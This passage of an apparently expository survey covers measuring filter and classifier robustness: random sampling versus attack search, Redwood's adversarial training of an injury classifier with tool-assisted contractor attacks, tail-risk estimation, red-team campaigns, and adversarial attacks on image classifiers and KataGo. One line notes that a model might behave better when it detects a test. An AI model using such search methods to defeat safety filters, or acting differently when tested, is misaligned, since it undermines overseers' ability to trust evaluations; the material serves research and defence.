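A defender can sometimes bound the effect of a chosen attack by adding randomness. Some image classifiers add Gaussian noise to each picture before classifying it. If an attacker shifts a picture by half the noise's standard deviation, in any direction, the total variation distance between the distributions of the noisy original and the noisy altered picture is about 20%. The chance of an error can therefore rise by at most 20 percentage points, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier. This bound requires a limit on the size of the change, and nobody has a similar limit for rewording a prompt.

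### Repeated tries and search

An attacker who knows nothing about the filter can still compensate for a low success rate by trying often. If each independent try succeeds one time in a thousand, the formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,995 | 95% |

The last row matches the 2,995 clean prompts that a tester needs at this failure rate, because attackers and testers who draw prompts at random are doing the same thing. So a clean result on 520 prompts is compatible with a filter that an attacker making 520 random tries would beat 95% of the time. If attackers together will make far more tries than the testers did, the owner should expect them to find failures the testers missed.

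The formula applies only if each attempt uses a newly drawn prompt. If an attacker draws one random prompt and sends it 1,000 times, the chance of getting past the filter stays at 0.1%, because the filter gives the same verdict every time.

However, attackers rarely guess blindly. If a lock has three dials of ten digits each, a thief who tries combinations in random order needs about 500 tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief can solve the dials one at a time and needs at most 30 tries. With ten dials, the difference is between billions of tries and 100. A filter that reveals a numerical score for each prompt is a bit like the lock that clicks, because the attacker can see which changes help. A filter that reveals only its verdict still gives the attacker some information, but less.

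### The injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much searching helps against a real system, a small language model. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must never introduce an injury to a character. One model proposed sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected any that seemed to contain an injury. The system failed when the classifier accepted a sentence that introduced an injury.

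They trained the classifier on ordinary story fragments and then attacked it in three rounds, adding the successful attacks to its training data each time. In the first round, contractors wrote attacks by hand. In the second, a language model paraphrased those attacks. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it, so they could tell when they were getting closer to a successful attack.

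The researchers also set the classifier to reject anything with more than about a 0.2% predicted chance of being injurious. This threshold rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, which was acceptable because readers judged the remaining sentences about as good as unfiltered ones.

They then evaluated the classifier in two ways. They ran it on 100,033 random fragments, of which people had labelled 2,447 injurious, and they timed how long contractors took to find a failure:

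| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injurious fragments missed in the random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes (95% interval 12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Average time without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

The random sample contained one failure in about 50,000 fragments. At that rate, someone reading random fragments would have had to read 64 a second to find failures as fast as the contractors did with the tool before adversarial training, and 32 a second to match them after it.

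The comparison slightly understates how robust the classifier is in use. The contractors could write the fourth sentence themselves, but in use that sentence comes from the other model, which might almost never produce what the contractors wrote. An attacker who controlled only the story would probably need more time than the contractors did.

The random sample also failed to show the improvement from adversarial training, which doubled the time the contractors needed to find an adversarial example. The number of misses in the sample stayed at two (one intermediate classifier had three). With so few failures, the 95% interval for the share of injuries missed runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so even a large change in the failure rate could have gone unnoticed. Ziegler and colleagues note that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure a classifier this reliable.

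Some of these results favor the filter's owner. Training only on the handwritten attacks and their paraphrases made attacks with the tool take longer, so the training carried over to a stronger kind of attack. The final classifier also resisted most of the attacks aimed at earlier classifiers. Attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of its remaining flaws predated the repairs.

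But the contractors also tended to submit borderline cases that only implied an injury. When the researchers used the tool, with different ideas about where to look, they found more blatant failures. After publication, one of them took about 40 minutes to build a graphic example that the final classifier accepted. Further checks showed that the classifier hadn't learned its own training attacks well. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it accepted more than 99% of a separate set of the tool-assisted attacks, most of which were injurious. The team came to suspect that much of the measured gain came from recognising signs that text had been written with the tool. They also said their first announcement had been too positive. These findings make the doubling weaker evidence of general robustness, but they don't affect the contrast between the random sample and the search.

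### Exponentially rarer, linearly harder

Large-deviation theory, the branch of probability that studies how quickly extreme events become unlikely, offers a general reason for the gap between sampling and searching. Each ten-digit dial added to a combination lock makes a random guess ten times less likely to open it, but adds only one digit to the combination. The chance of opening the lock by accident therefore falls exponentially with the number of dials, while the length of the combination grows linearly.

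The theory extends this to many systems in which a failure requires many small things to go wrong. If N measures the amount of protection, the probability of failure is roughly e^(−NJ), where J is a constant that depends on the system. The negative logarithm of a probability is called its surprise, measured in nats, so the surprise of a failure is about NJ. An attacker who can steer events has to supply that much surprise, and would do so by the most likely route to failure. As N grows, failures become exponentially rarer, but the surprise the attacker has to supply grows only in proportion to N.

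In Redwood's results, 2.4% of random fragments were injurious without the classifier, and with it, about 0.002% were injurious and got through. The classifier made failures about 1,200 times rarer, but their surprise (negative log probability) rose less than threefold, from 3.7 to 10.8 nats.

The weak point of the argument is that surprise, counted in nats, measures only how much an attacker has to specify, and working out what to specify can take far longer than specifying it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives an extreme example, though for another purpose. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 apparently random bits. The surprise of one particular output is only 177 nats, but no computer can feasibly find an input that produces it, because a near miss gives no information about how to get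 closer.

So the linear estimate of an attacker's effort assumes that the search goes perfectly. If a system reveals nothing about the attacker's progress, searching can be as hard as guessing, and the exponential improvement does protect the system. Neural networks seem to be closer to the clicking lock, since their scores usually change gradually with the input and attackers can often use those changes to guide the search. The injury classifier results don't show how close, because nobody timed the contractors against a series of classifiers with measurably different random failure rates.

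### Estimating the tail without finding a failure

Defenders also have trouble finding attacks that are hard for attackers to find. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a failure without producing one. It treats the red team, the people who attack a system to test it, as a random process that generates inputs. Even if the team has found no failures, this process still has some probability of finding one, and the model's internal structure may help estimate that probability.

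The proposal's example is a detector that raises an alarm when a model's output is extreme in 20 directions at once. If a separate internal feature drives each direction, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs, treating the features as independent gives an alarm probability of (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. Sampling could not have produced that estimate, but the estimate could be badly wrong because the features may tend to occur together.

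Wu and Hilton, who work at the centre, tested the idea on three small language models with one, two and four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a failure, they used the model predicting one particular word or word fragment as the next in a sequence. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions to measure how rare each prediction was, and selected predictions with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested how well each estimation method could estimate these probabilities using only 65,536 runs.

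They compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that cause the rare prediction, then corrects for the search. If the search made an input 1,000 times more likely than normal, a success on that input counts as a thousandth of a success. Activation extrapolation works from the model's internal states instead, without finding such inputs. Its main version records the state just before the output for many random inputs, splits each state into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would cause the prediction. The method relies on the two parts being independent.

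Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than random sampling. This is disappointing for the proposal because importance sampling is a form of attack search and will fail wherever the search fails. The SHA-256 example was meant to show why extrapolation might still be useful. Treating the function as random lets anyone estimate the probability of a chosen output at about 2^−256, even though nobody can find an input that produces it.

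The ranking may also depend on the scoring. Search methods often found nothing and estimated a probability of zero, for which the score was undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor of a real system wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaced the score with one that allows zeros and added a method that works in stages. The method estimates how often the model's internal state gets part of the way to the target, then how often those states get further, and multiplies the results. When underestimates and overestimates counted about the same, it was more accurate than extrapolation on the one- and four-layer models and about equal on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, which might be right for a safety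 audit, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. The models are tiny, and the failures are single predictions on artificial text.

Even a perfect estimate would be an average over some distribution, so it could cover chosen attacks only if that distribution were wide enough. By the inequality at the start of this section, if every possible input has probability at least q, and a filter always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, then an average failure rate below q means the filter never fails. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read), there are about 10^470 different 100-token prompts. Ruling out every failure under a uniform distribution would therefore require an estimate below 10^−470, and almost all of the prompts would be gibberish. A narrower distribution gives a more realistic estimate but can leave out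 the attack that matters. The Alignment Research Center concedes that if the red team's process cannot produce a particular input, the estimate won't show what the model does with it.

### Counting campaigns instead of prompts

The law of large numbers applies again if each trial is a campaign, meaning one complete attempt by an attacker with a stated budget. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, basing each on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A company could recruit 59 attackers at random from a defined group, give each a day with the filter, and count how many get through. If none do, and they worked independently, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such campaigns would succeed.

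This result covers adaptive attackers, because each of the 59 was free to adapt. The adaptation happens within each trial, so the trials are still independent draws as long as every campaign starts from scratch. If the attackers share notes, or if the company repairs the filter between campaigns, the outcomes no longer come from one fixed distribution.

The bound applies only to that group and that budget. Redwood's times show how much the budget matters. If a contractor with the tool is equally likely to find a failure in any minute, with an average of 26 minutes, then the chance of success is:

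| Budget per campaign | Before adversarial training | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 32% | 17% |
| 26 minutes | 86% | 63% |
| 2 hours | Over 99.9% | 99% |

Adversarial training looks like a large improvement when attackers have five minutes, but it hardly matters when they have two hours. An attacker from outside the sampled group, with more skill or more time, produces campaigns from a different distribution, so all the earlier difficulties of measuring the shift apply here too.

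The value of a failed campaign as evidence also depends on the attacker's skill. In Kaur's illustration, if a campaign would beat 90% of vulnerable models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure reduces the odds that the model is vulnerable by a factor of nine. Ordinary testing at a failure rate of one in a thousand would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same. But if the campaign would also beat 85% of acceptable models, even five failures in a row reduce the odds by less than a factor of eight. These percentages are invented, and a company would have to estimate its own. To estimate the share of vulnerable models the campaign would beat, Kaur suggests a positive control, in which the same attackers also try to break a model already known to be vulnerable. If they can't, their failure to break the new model means little. Kaur writes that almost no AI company reports such a figure.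 The control can also mislead if the new model behaves better whenever it detects a test.

### Learning from an unknown attacker

So far, the defence has stayed fixed. An owner who can see successful attacks might instead let attackers in, repair the filter each time, and hope that the attacks eventually run out. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) examines when that hope is justified. In its model, an attacker can change each input in certain ways, and the learner finds out what those ways are only through attacks. The paper considers three kinds of access to these attacks.

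The most generous version is a perfect attack oracle, which takes a classifier and a correctly labelled example and either returns a change that fools the classifier or guarantees that none exists. Real attack programs can't give that guarantee, so another version uses an imperfect attacker, which may miss changes that would work. In the third, the learner faces a live attacker who knows the current classifier. Whenever an attack succeeds, the learner receives the altered input and its correct label, then updates the classifier.

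They prove that a suitable learner facing the live attacker suffers only a limited number of successful attacks, whatever changes the attacker can make. In the simplest case, the learner starts with a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is always right. It keeps every rule that agrees with the labels so far and classifies each new input by majority vote. When an attack succeeds, the majority was wrong, so the learner discards at least half of the remaining rules. If it starts with a million rules, at most 19 attacks can succeed.

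The Littlestone dimension refines this count and extends it to infinite lists. It is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force by repeatedly showing an input and declaring the learner's answer wrong, as long as some rule on the list still agrees with everything the opponent has said. The best learner gives the answer that, if wrong, would leave the set of rules with the smaller dimension. Each mistake then lowers the dimension of the remaining rules by at least one, and once it reaches zero, no further attack works.

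One example is a filter that scores each prompt and blocks those above a cutoff. With 1,024 possible cutoffs, the dimension is 10, because an opponent who always asks about the middle of the remaining range can halve it ten times. If the cutoff can be any real number, the opponent can keep halving the range forever, so the dimension is infinite and no learner can guarantee a limit on the number of successful attacks. Yet a cutoff is among the easiest things to learn from random examples, since a modest sample locates it closely enough for the average case. A rule can therefore be easy to learn from sampled attacks while chosen attacks keep succeeding without limit. Montasser and colleagues show that, in the cutoff example, even complete knowledge of the unattacked inputs doesn't help.

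A company that wants to finish its repairs before release can use Montasser and colleagues' result for the imperfect attacker. It trains against the attacker, repairs the classifier after each successful attack, and releases the first version that survives a long enough run of new attacks. Suppose the dimension is 10, so there are at most 11 versions. If the released version has survived 537 attacks in a row, the company can be 95% confident that the same attacker would succeed less than 1% of the time. This is the zero-failure bound with an allowance for 11 versions, and it holds despite the repairs because each version faces new attacks. The attacker may inspect the classifier and tailor every attack to it, but must use the same procedure before and after release. They leave open whether a similar guarantee is possible for attackers who change their methods.

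Real systems may not meet the other assumptions either. The limit on successful attacks holds only if some rule on the learner's list withstands every permitted change, and nobody knows whether any neural network of a given size does. The learner must also notice each successful attack and find out its correct label. The owner of a chatbot filter may never hear about a prompt that got through, and Redwood needed at least two people to label each attack, plus a third when they disagreed.

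The limit can also be finite but too large to be useful. A classifier with 304 million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has at most 2^(4.9 billion) possible settings, so its Littlestone dimension is at most 4.9 billion. The true dimension could be much lower, but nobody has a useful estimate, and for some kinds of failure even one successful attack is too many. Companies also don't use the learner in the proof, which has to keep track of every rule still consistent with past examples. They retrain a single network, and training it on new attacks can make it vulnerable to old ones again. Researchers therefore have to test by experiment whether repeated repair ever finishes, as they have tried to do with Go programs.

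## Image classifiers tested on kinds of attack absent from training

Both bounds for a shifted generator require the owner to know how the new attacks relate to the old ones. Researchers have tried to measure that relation by testing image classifiers on kinds of altered images left out of training. Images suit these experiments because a program can generate any number of attacks of a given kind and search for the most damaging.

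### Limits on how far a picture may change

To a computer, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. An attack alters some of these numbers so that people still see a dog but the network reports something else. Most research keeps the alteration small by limiting one of three quantities:

| Limit | What it restricts | Adding 4 to every number | Changing one number by 200 |
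| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L-infinity | The largest single change | 4 | 200 |
| L2 | The square root of the sum of squared changes | 1,552 | 200 |
| L1 | The sum of the sizes of all changes | 602,112 | 200 |

An L-infinity limit of 4 allows a faint change to every pixel but rules out a single bright dot, while an L2 or L1 limit of 200 allows the dot but rules out the faint change.

These limits are easy to state and search within, but they leave out many possible changes to an image. Sliding a picture sideways by a few pixels can change many of the numbers, though people hardly notice. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, point out that networks hardened against L-infinity changes still fail on small shifts and rotations. Other researchers had by then fooled networks with stickers, fake eyeglasses and 3D-printed objects, which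 are hard even to describe mathematically.

### "Unforeseen attacks"

Kang and colleagues adversarially trained each network on one kind of distortion, then tested it on five: the three limits on pixel changes, elastic warping, and changes to a picture's compressed JPEG form. Much the same team then wrote OpenAI's study of unforeseen adversaries, which introduced the term "unforeseen attack" for one that the defence's designer doesn't know about and that leaves the picture's true label unchanged. An expanded version of the study covers 48 adversarially trained networks and adds fog, snow and a striped pattern called Gabor noise. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness and direction of the snowflakes to do the most harm.

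Each distortion has its own scale, and no obvious rule says how much snow equals a brightness change of 8, so the sizes chosen for a test can decide its result. For example, a network hardened against L2 changes seemed to resist small elastic warps but failed on larger ones.

The team therefore set the range of sizes for each distortion using a network trained on that distortion. The range starts at the largest size at which this network is still about as accurate as an ordinary network is on unaltered pictures. It ends at the smallest size that either pushes the trained network's accuracy below 25% or confuses people. Within this range, the team picked six sizes at which the trained networks' accuracies came closest to those for L-infinity.

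The Unforeseen Attack Robustness score, or UAR, is then

UAR = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at the six sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies that training on this distortion achieves at those sizes)

A score near 100 means the network does about as well as one trained on the distortion. For L-infinity, the six accuracies in the denominator fall from 84.6% to 12.9% and add up to 362.8. An ordinary network's score of 7.3 therefore corresponds to an average accuracy of about 4.4%.

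The last column below is the mean score over six distortions that none of these networks trained on: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | L-infinity score | L2 score | Mean score on six unseen distortions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, size 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L-infinity, size 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
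| L-infinity, size 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, size 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Every hardened network in the table did better on the unseen distortions than the ordinary one, so robustness transferred. But the network trained at size 16 did worse on those distortions than the one trained at size 4, even though someone who tested only L-infinity attacks would prefer the size-16 network.

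OpenAI interprets the decline as the network fitting L-infinity changes and doing worse on everything else. Part of the decline may simply reflect a general loss of accuracy. Between sizes 4 and 16, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 11%, the same proportion as the mean unseen score. But between sizes 16 and 32, the unseen score fell by 15% and accuracy on unaltered pictures by only 5%. The L2 score, which also measures robustness to a distortion absent from these networks' training, dropped from 73.6 at size 4 to 41.9 at size 32, far more than the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures can explain.

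Training a classifier against one kind of attack can make it less accurate on others, which researchers call negative transfer. This isn't limited to training against L-infinity attacks. In Kang and colleagues' first experiment, training against large elastic warps generally improved accuracy on large warps and reduced it on every other kind of attack.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that such a trade-off is unavoidable for one simple task. In this task, one number in the input is a strong clue to the right answer, and all the others are weak clues. A network that relies on the strong clue can withstand a small change to every number, but an attacker can hide that clue among the others by shifting the picture. If the network instead ignores the places where the strong clue might be and adds up the weak clues, it can withstand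 shifts, but small changes to every number can cancel the weak clues. Real pictures are much more complicated, so this result shows only that negative transfer need not come from a fault in the training method.

Training on more kinds of attack didn't help much. Training against L-infinity and L2 attacks together took twice the computing power of training against L2 alone and raised the best mean score from 50.7 to 50.9. Some methods that use no attacks in training helped a little. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple alterations, raised an undefended network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its ordinary accuracy.

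### A bound based on how far features move

Dai and colleagues, who separated the error caused by a shift in attacks from sampling error, also tried to bound the error caused by the shift, L(T) − L(S). S is the set of changes used in training, which they call the source threat model. T is the set available to the real attacker, which they call the target threat model. They assume that T contains everything in S and more. In this result, L is an average training loss, a continuous measure of how wrong the network is, rather than a failure rate.

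They treat a network as two parts: a feature extractor h, which turns a picture into a list of features, and a classifier, which turns the features into an answer. The variation of h over T measures how far an attacker can move the features. For each picture, take the two altered versions in T whose features are furthest apart, measure the distance between them, and average over pictures:

V(h, T) = average over pictures x of the maximum of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖, for x₁ and x₂ in T(x)

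The bound is then

L(T) − L(S) ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

where σ is the most by which the classifier can stretch a distance between features, and ρ is the most by which the loss can change per unit of change in the classifier's output.

For any picture, the worst version that T allows and the worst version that S allows both belong to T, so the distance between their features is at most the variation for that picture. The classifier multiplies that distance by at most σ, and the loss multiplies the result by at most ρ. Averaging over pictures gives the bound.

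To calculate the bound for an unseen attack T, the defender has to know how far T can move the features, which is more or less what the defender doesn't know about an unseen attack. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that an "expansion function" s exists such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h under consideration, where s shrinks to zero as its input does. If s exists, the defender can lower the bound for T by reducing the variation over the known attacks S, without knowing T exactly.

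But whether s exists depends on T. They prove that it exists when both sets consist of changes limited by L-infinity, L1, L2 or similar measures, the features are linear functions of the picture, and the direction of change that affects the features most does so at most a fixed number of times as much as the one that affects them least. Under those conditions, a network that hardly reacts to one kind of small change can't react strongly to another. But if S contains only the unaltered picture, its variation is zero for every network and gives no information about T.

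Dai and colleagues had measurements for real neural networks but no proof. For each of two source attacks, they calculated both variations on 315 snapshots of networks in training and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the target variation. The targets were again L-infinity and L2 changes. They acknowledge that an expansion function may not exist for neural networks, and that the bound can be too loose to predict the loss on an unforeseen attack.

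The bound did lead to a useful training method. They added the source variation to the training objective as a penalty and tested the networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. A picture counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all the attacks tested: the training attack, larger L-infinity and L2 changes, a spatial warp and a recolouring. The penalty raised the share of correct pictures from 2.5% to 12.6% with L-infinity training and from 0.3% to 11.8% with L2 training. Accuracy on the training attack barely changed, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 82.8% to 72.9% with L-infinity training and from 88.5% to 85.2% with L2 training.

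### Eighteen more attacks

In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the OpenAI study around a larger benchmark, ImageNet-UA, with nineteen distortions outside the usual limits. Eighteen were either new or new versions of earlier ones. The team chose eight for the main score, partly for variety and partly because these attacks worked on networks of many sizes. Four are elastic, JPEG, snow and Gabor. The other four overlay rings like wood grain, overlay coloured polygons, shift colours in horizontal bands, or make the picture blocky. Developers can tune their defences on the remaining eleven and keep the eight for testing.

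The new score, UA2, is a network's average accuracy over the eight distortions at a medium size, with a search for the worst case within each distortion. Most of the attacked pictures were still recognisable to people, who correctly identified 91.2% of them, compared with 95.4% of the originals.

The table gives the main training comparisons, with figures from the paper's tables. PixMix blends training pictures with other patterns. Meta Noise Generation trains a second network to choose the changes that the classifier learns from. Perceptual training limits changes by an estimate of how different the original and changed pictures look to people.

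| Pictures | Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Average accuracy on the eight distortions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.1% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | 54.5% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet | L2 | 56.1% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Meta Noise Generation | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 categories | L2 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
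| ImageNet, 100 categories | Perceptual | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| ImageNet, 100 categories | Perceptual, with the variation penalty | 69.4% | 29.5% |

Some of the gains are smaller than the paper's main text suggests. There, Meta Noise Generation raises the score from 21.4% to 51.1%, but the 21.4% belongs to a weak L2-trained network. A network with L-infinity training in the same appendix table scored 39.8%. Plain L-infinity training on a version of CIFAR-10 a thousand times larger, made up of generated images, reached 51.5%.

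Among adversarially trained networks, those more robust to the known L-infinity attack also tended to do better on the eight unseen distortions, but L-infinity robustness was a poor predictor for other networks. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network without adversarial training, classified 0.0% of images correctly under the L-infinity attack and 19.2% under the unseen distortions. Its accuracy under the distortions was higher than that of either adversarially trained ImageNet network in the table.

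Kaufmann and colleagues also tested the networks on distortions with random settings, instead of searching for settings that caused errors. With random settings, the ordinary ImageNet network classified 55.2% of pictures correctly and the L2-trained network 43.2%. With the search, the ordinary network classified 1.6% correctly and the L2-trained network 13.9%. Random testing would therefore have favored the network that was less robust to an attacker.

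### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested CIFAR-10 networks on twelve attacks, including the eight from ImageNet-UA. The networks below were trained only on L2 attacks. One was also trained with a penalty on how far an attack moved its output from its output on the unaltered image.

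| Attack | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 (used in training) | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| Glitch (shifted colour bands) | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| Wood | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Gabor | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| JPEG | 64.2% | 66.8% |
| Elastic | 45.1% | 48.8% |
| Recolouring | 33.7% | 51.0% |
| Kaleidoscope (polygons) | 30.1% | 28.8% |
| L-infinity | 29.4% | 34.2% |
| Snow | 24.6% | 28.7% |
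| Pixel (blocks) | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| Spatial warp | 0.8% | 17.4% |
| Worst of the twelve for each picture | 0.1% | 5.9% |

Robustness to the known attack predicts average robustness to unseen attacks fairly well, but it hardly predicts robustness to individual ones. Without the penalty, the network averages about 42% on the eleven unseen attacks. That is a lot of transfer, given that the undefended CIFAR-10 network in Kaufmann and colleagues' tests averaged 7.4% on their eight attacks. But the eleven results have a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, so a guess based on the average would typically be far off for another unseen attack from the same pool. Some of that spread comes from the sizes the researchers chose for each attack. An attacker who can choose among all twelve attacks for each picture fools the network on almost every one.

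The two networks also score almost the same on the L2 attack they trained on, at 70.0% and 70.3%, so further testing with L2 attacks would not have revealed that one of them is much better against the warp and the recolouring.

A network trained on L-infinity attacks with a penalty based on random noise had the highest accuracy against the worst of the twelve attacks, at 8.4%. Its accuracy on the L-infinity attack fell from 51.0% to 40.6%.

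The 2025 paper also gives a new bound on the difference in loss between two attacks. This bound drops the assumption that the new attack includes the old one, but it depends on how far each attack can move the network's output. The defender still has to know this distance for the new attack.

The same experiments measured how much robustness to earlier attacks a network loses when it is trained on new ones. A network trained against L2 attacks classified 69.7% of images correctly under those attacks and 2.1% under the warp. After further training on the warp alone, its accuracy rose to 54.5% on the warp but fell to 45.5% on L2. Training it next on L-infinity attacks cut its accuracy on the warp to 11.2%. With the penalty applied throughout, L2 accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2% after the warp training, and warp accuracy fell from 61.5% to 47.3% after the L-infinity training. Training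 on old attacks along with new ones also helped preserve robustness to the old ones.

Other recent work uses "unseen" for shifts of very different sizes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 training configurations, all trained to resist L-infinity attacks and tested on L1 and L2 attacks and on ordinary damage such as blur. Convolutional networks, an older design, often did best if they had first learned from large labelled collections. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) built a single network that copes with attack sizes absent from its training, but the type of attack stays the same. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tests networks on pictures with patches stuck onto them. The patches are new images of a familiar kind, which makes them closer to new examples of a known attack than to a new type of attack, yet the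 paper describes most of an earlier study's fine-tuned networks as ineffective at generalising.

Robustness seems to transfer better to new pictures than to new attacks. *RobustBench* (2020), a public comparison of hardened classifiers, tested CIFAR-10 networks on related collections of pictures using the same type of attack. Networks that were more robust on the original pictures were also clearly more robust on the new ones.

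Results from 2026 on new types of attack are mixed. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector that tries to recognise attacked images rather than classify them correctly. After training on two attack methods, the detector was right 93.5% to 97.5% of the time on four others. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes a method that cleans each image before it is classified. The paper reports 65.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L1 attacks and 73.6% under L2 attacks, and treats both types as unseen.

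*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) found much weaker transfer in programs that detect faked faces, even between closely related attacks. The researchers trained five detectors on a single-step attack, which then succeeded at most 1.4% of the time. A many-step version of the same attack succeeded 52% to 72% of the time against four of the detectors and 7.9% of the time against the fifth. Training on the many-step attack transferred better, though the single-step attack still succeeded between 7% and 43% of the time.

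### Search inside a type of attack

In one comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues, accuracy was 74.1% under a random search with 1,000 tries per image and 7.2% under a search guided by the network's internals. Even the guided search covered only attack types that the experimenters had fixed in advance, and they favoured types that suit guided search and work on any image dataset.

The held-out scores therefore estimate transfer among those types, not resistance to an attacker who invents a new type to beat a particular network.

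A stronger search for attacks can also overturn a robustness score, even when the type of attack stays the same. DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images without adversarial training, scored highest on the eight unseen distortions, at 27.7%. It also kept 15.3% accuracy under the standard L-infinity attack. When Kaufmann and colleagues used a stronger set of search methods with the same L-infinity limit, its accuracy dropped to 0.0%, while the accuracy of a network trained against L-infinity attacks dropped only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The 27.7% score came from a standard search, so it may be too high as well.

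## Go programs trained on hand-written attack positions

In the image experiments, researchers chose the types of attack in advance. Experiments with the board game Go are closer to the filter owner's problem, because an attacker may use any legal strategy, including one nobody has seen before. Researchers found an attack, a developer trained the program on examples of it, and the researchers then searched for new attacks on the retrained program, which is the whole cycle the owner worries about.

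### KataGo and the cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than people do. It learns by self-play, playing against itself and training a neural network on the games. KataGo's website lists more than 95 million training games since November 2020. Given a position, the network estimates who will win and which moves look promising. Before each move, KataGo searches by trying possible continuations and applying the network to the positions they lead to. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

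*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that KataGo's 2022 network was about as good as a top-100 European player when it played without search, and much better than the best humans when it used 4,096 visits per move. A Korean news report from July 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), describes the first official win by a professional over KataGo, by Shin Jin-seo, who started with a two-stone advantage.

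Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into ending the game while behind. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, then repeated the training. The new adversary learned a different attack, the cyclic attack, in which it makes a small group of stones, lures KataGo into surrounding them with a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but its network rates the ring as safe until it is too late.

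The cyclic adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits. Yet it plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. The same strategy worked against several other top programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

### Why Go should favour the defender

In a follow-up by an overlapping team, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) asked whether a defender could fix this. They gave several reasons to expect success. KataGo is already far better than people on average, which is not true of most image classifiers or language models. An attacker has only a few hundred legal moves to choose from each turn. Resisting an opponent's tricks is part of playing Go well, so it shouldn't require giving up ordinary skill. The defender also had a clear target, since people can understand the cyclic attack and easily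 teach a beginner to defend against it.

Another advantage of using Go to test repairs is that an attack has clearly succeeded when the program loses, so nobody has to argue about labels.

The attackers in these experiments are adaptive, meaning that each new adversary trained against the finished defence, for as many practice games as the researchers could run. Tseng and colleagues measured the computing used for this training in GPU-days (one GPU-day is a day of computing on one V100 graphics processor) and compared it with the computing used to train the program under attack.

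### Attack positions in self-play

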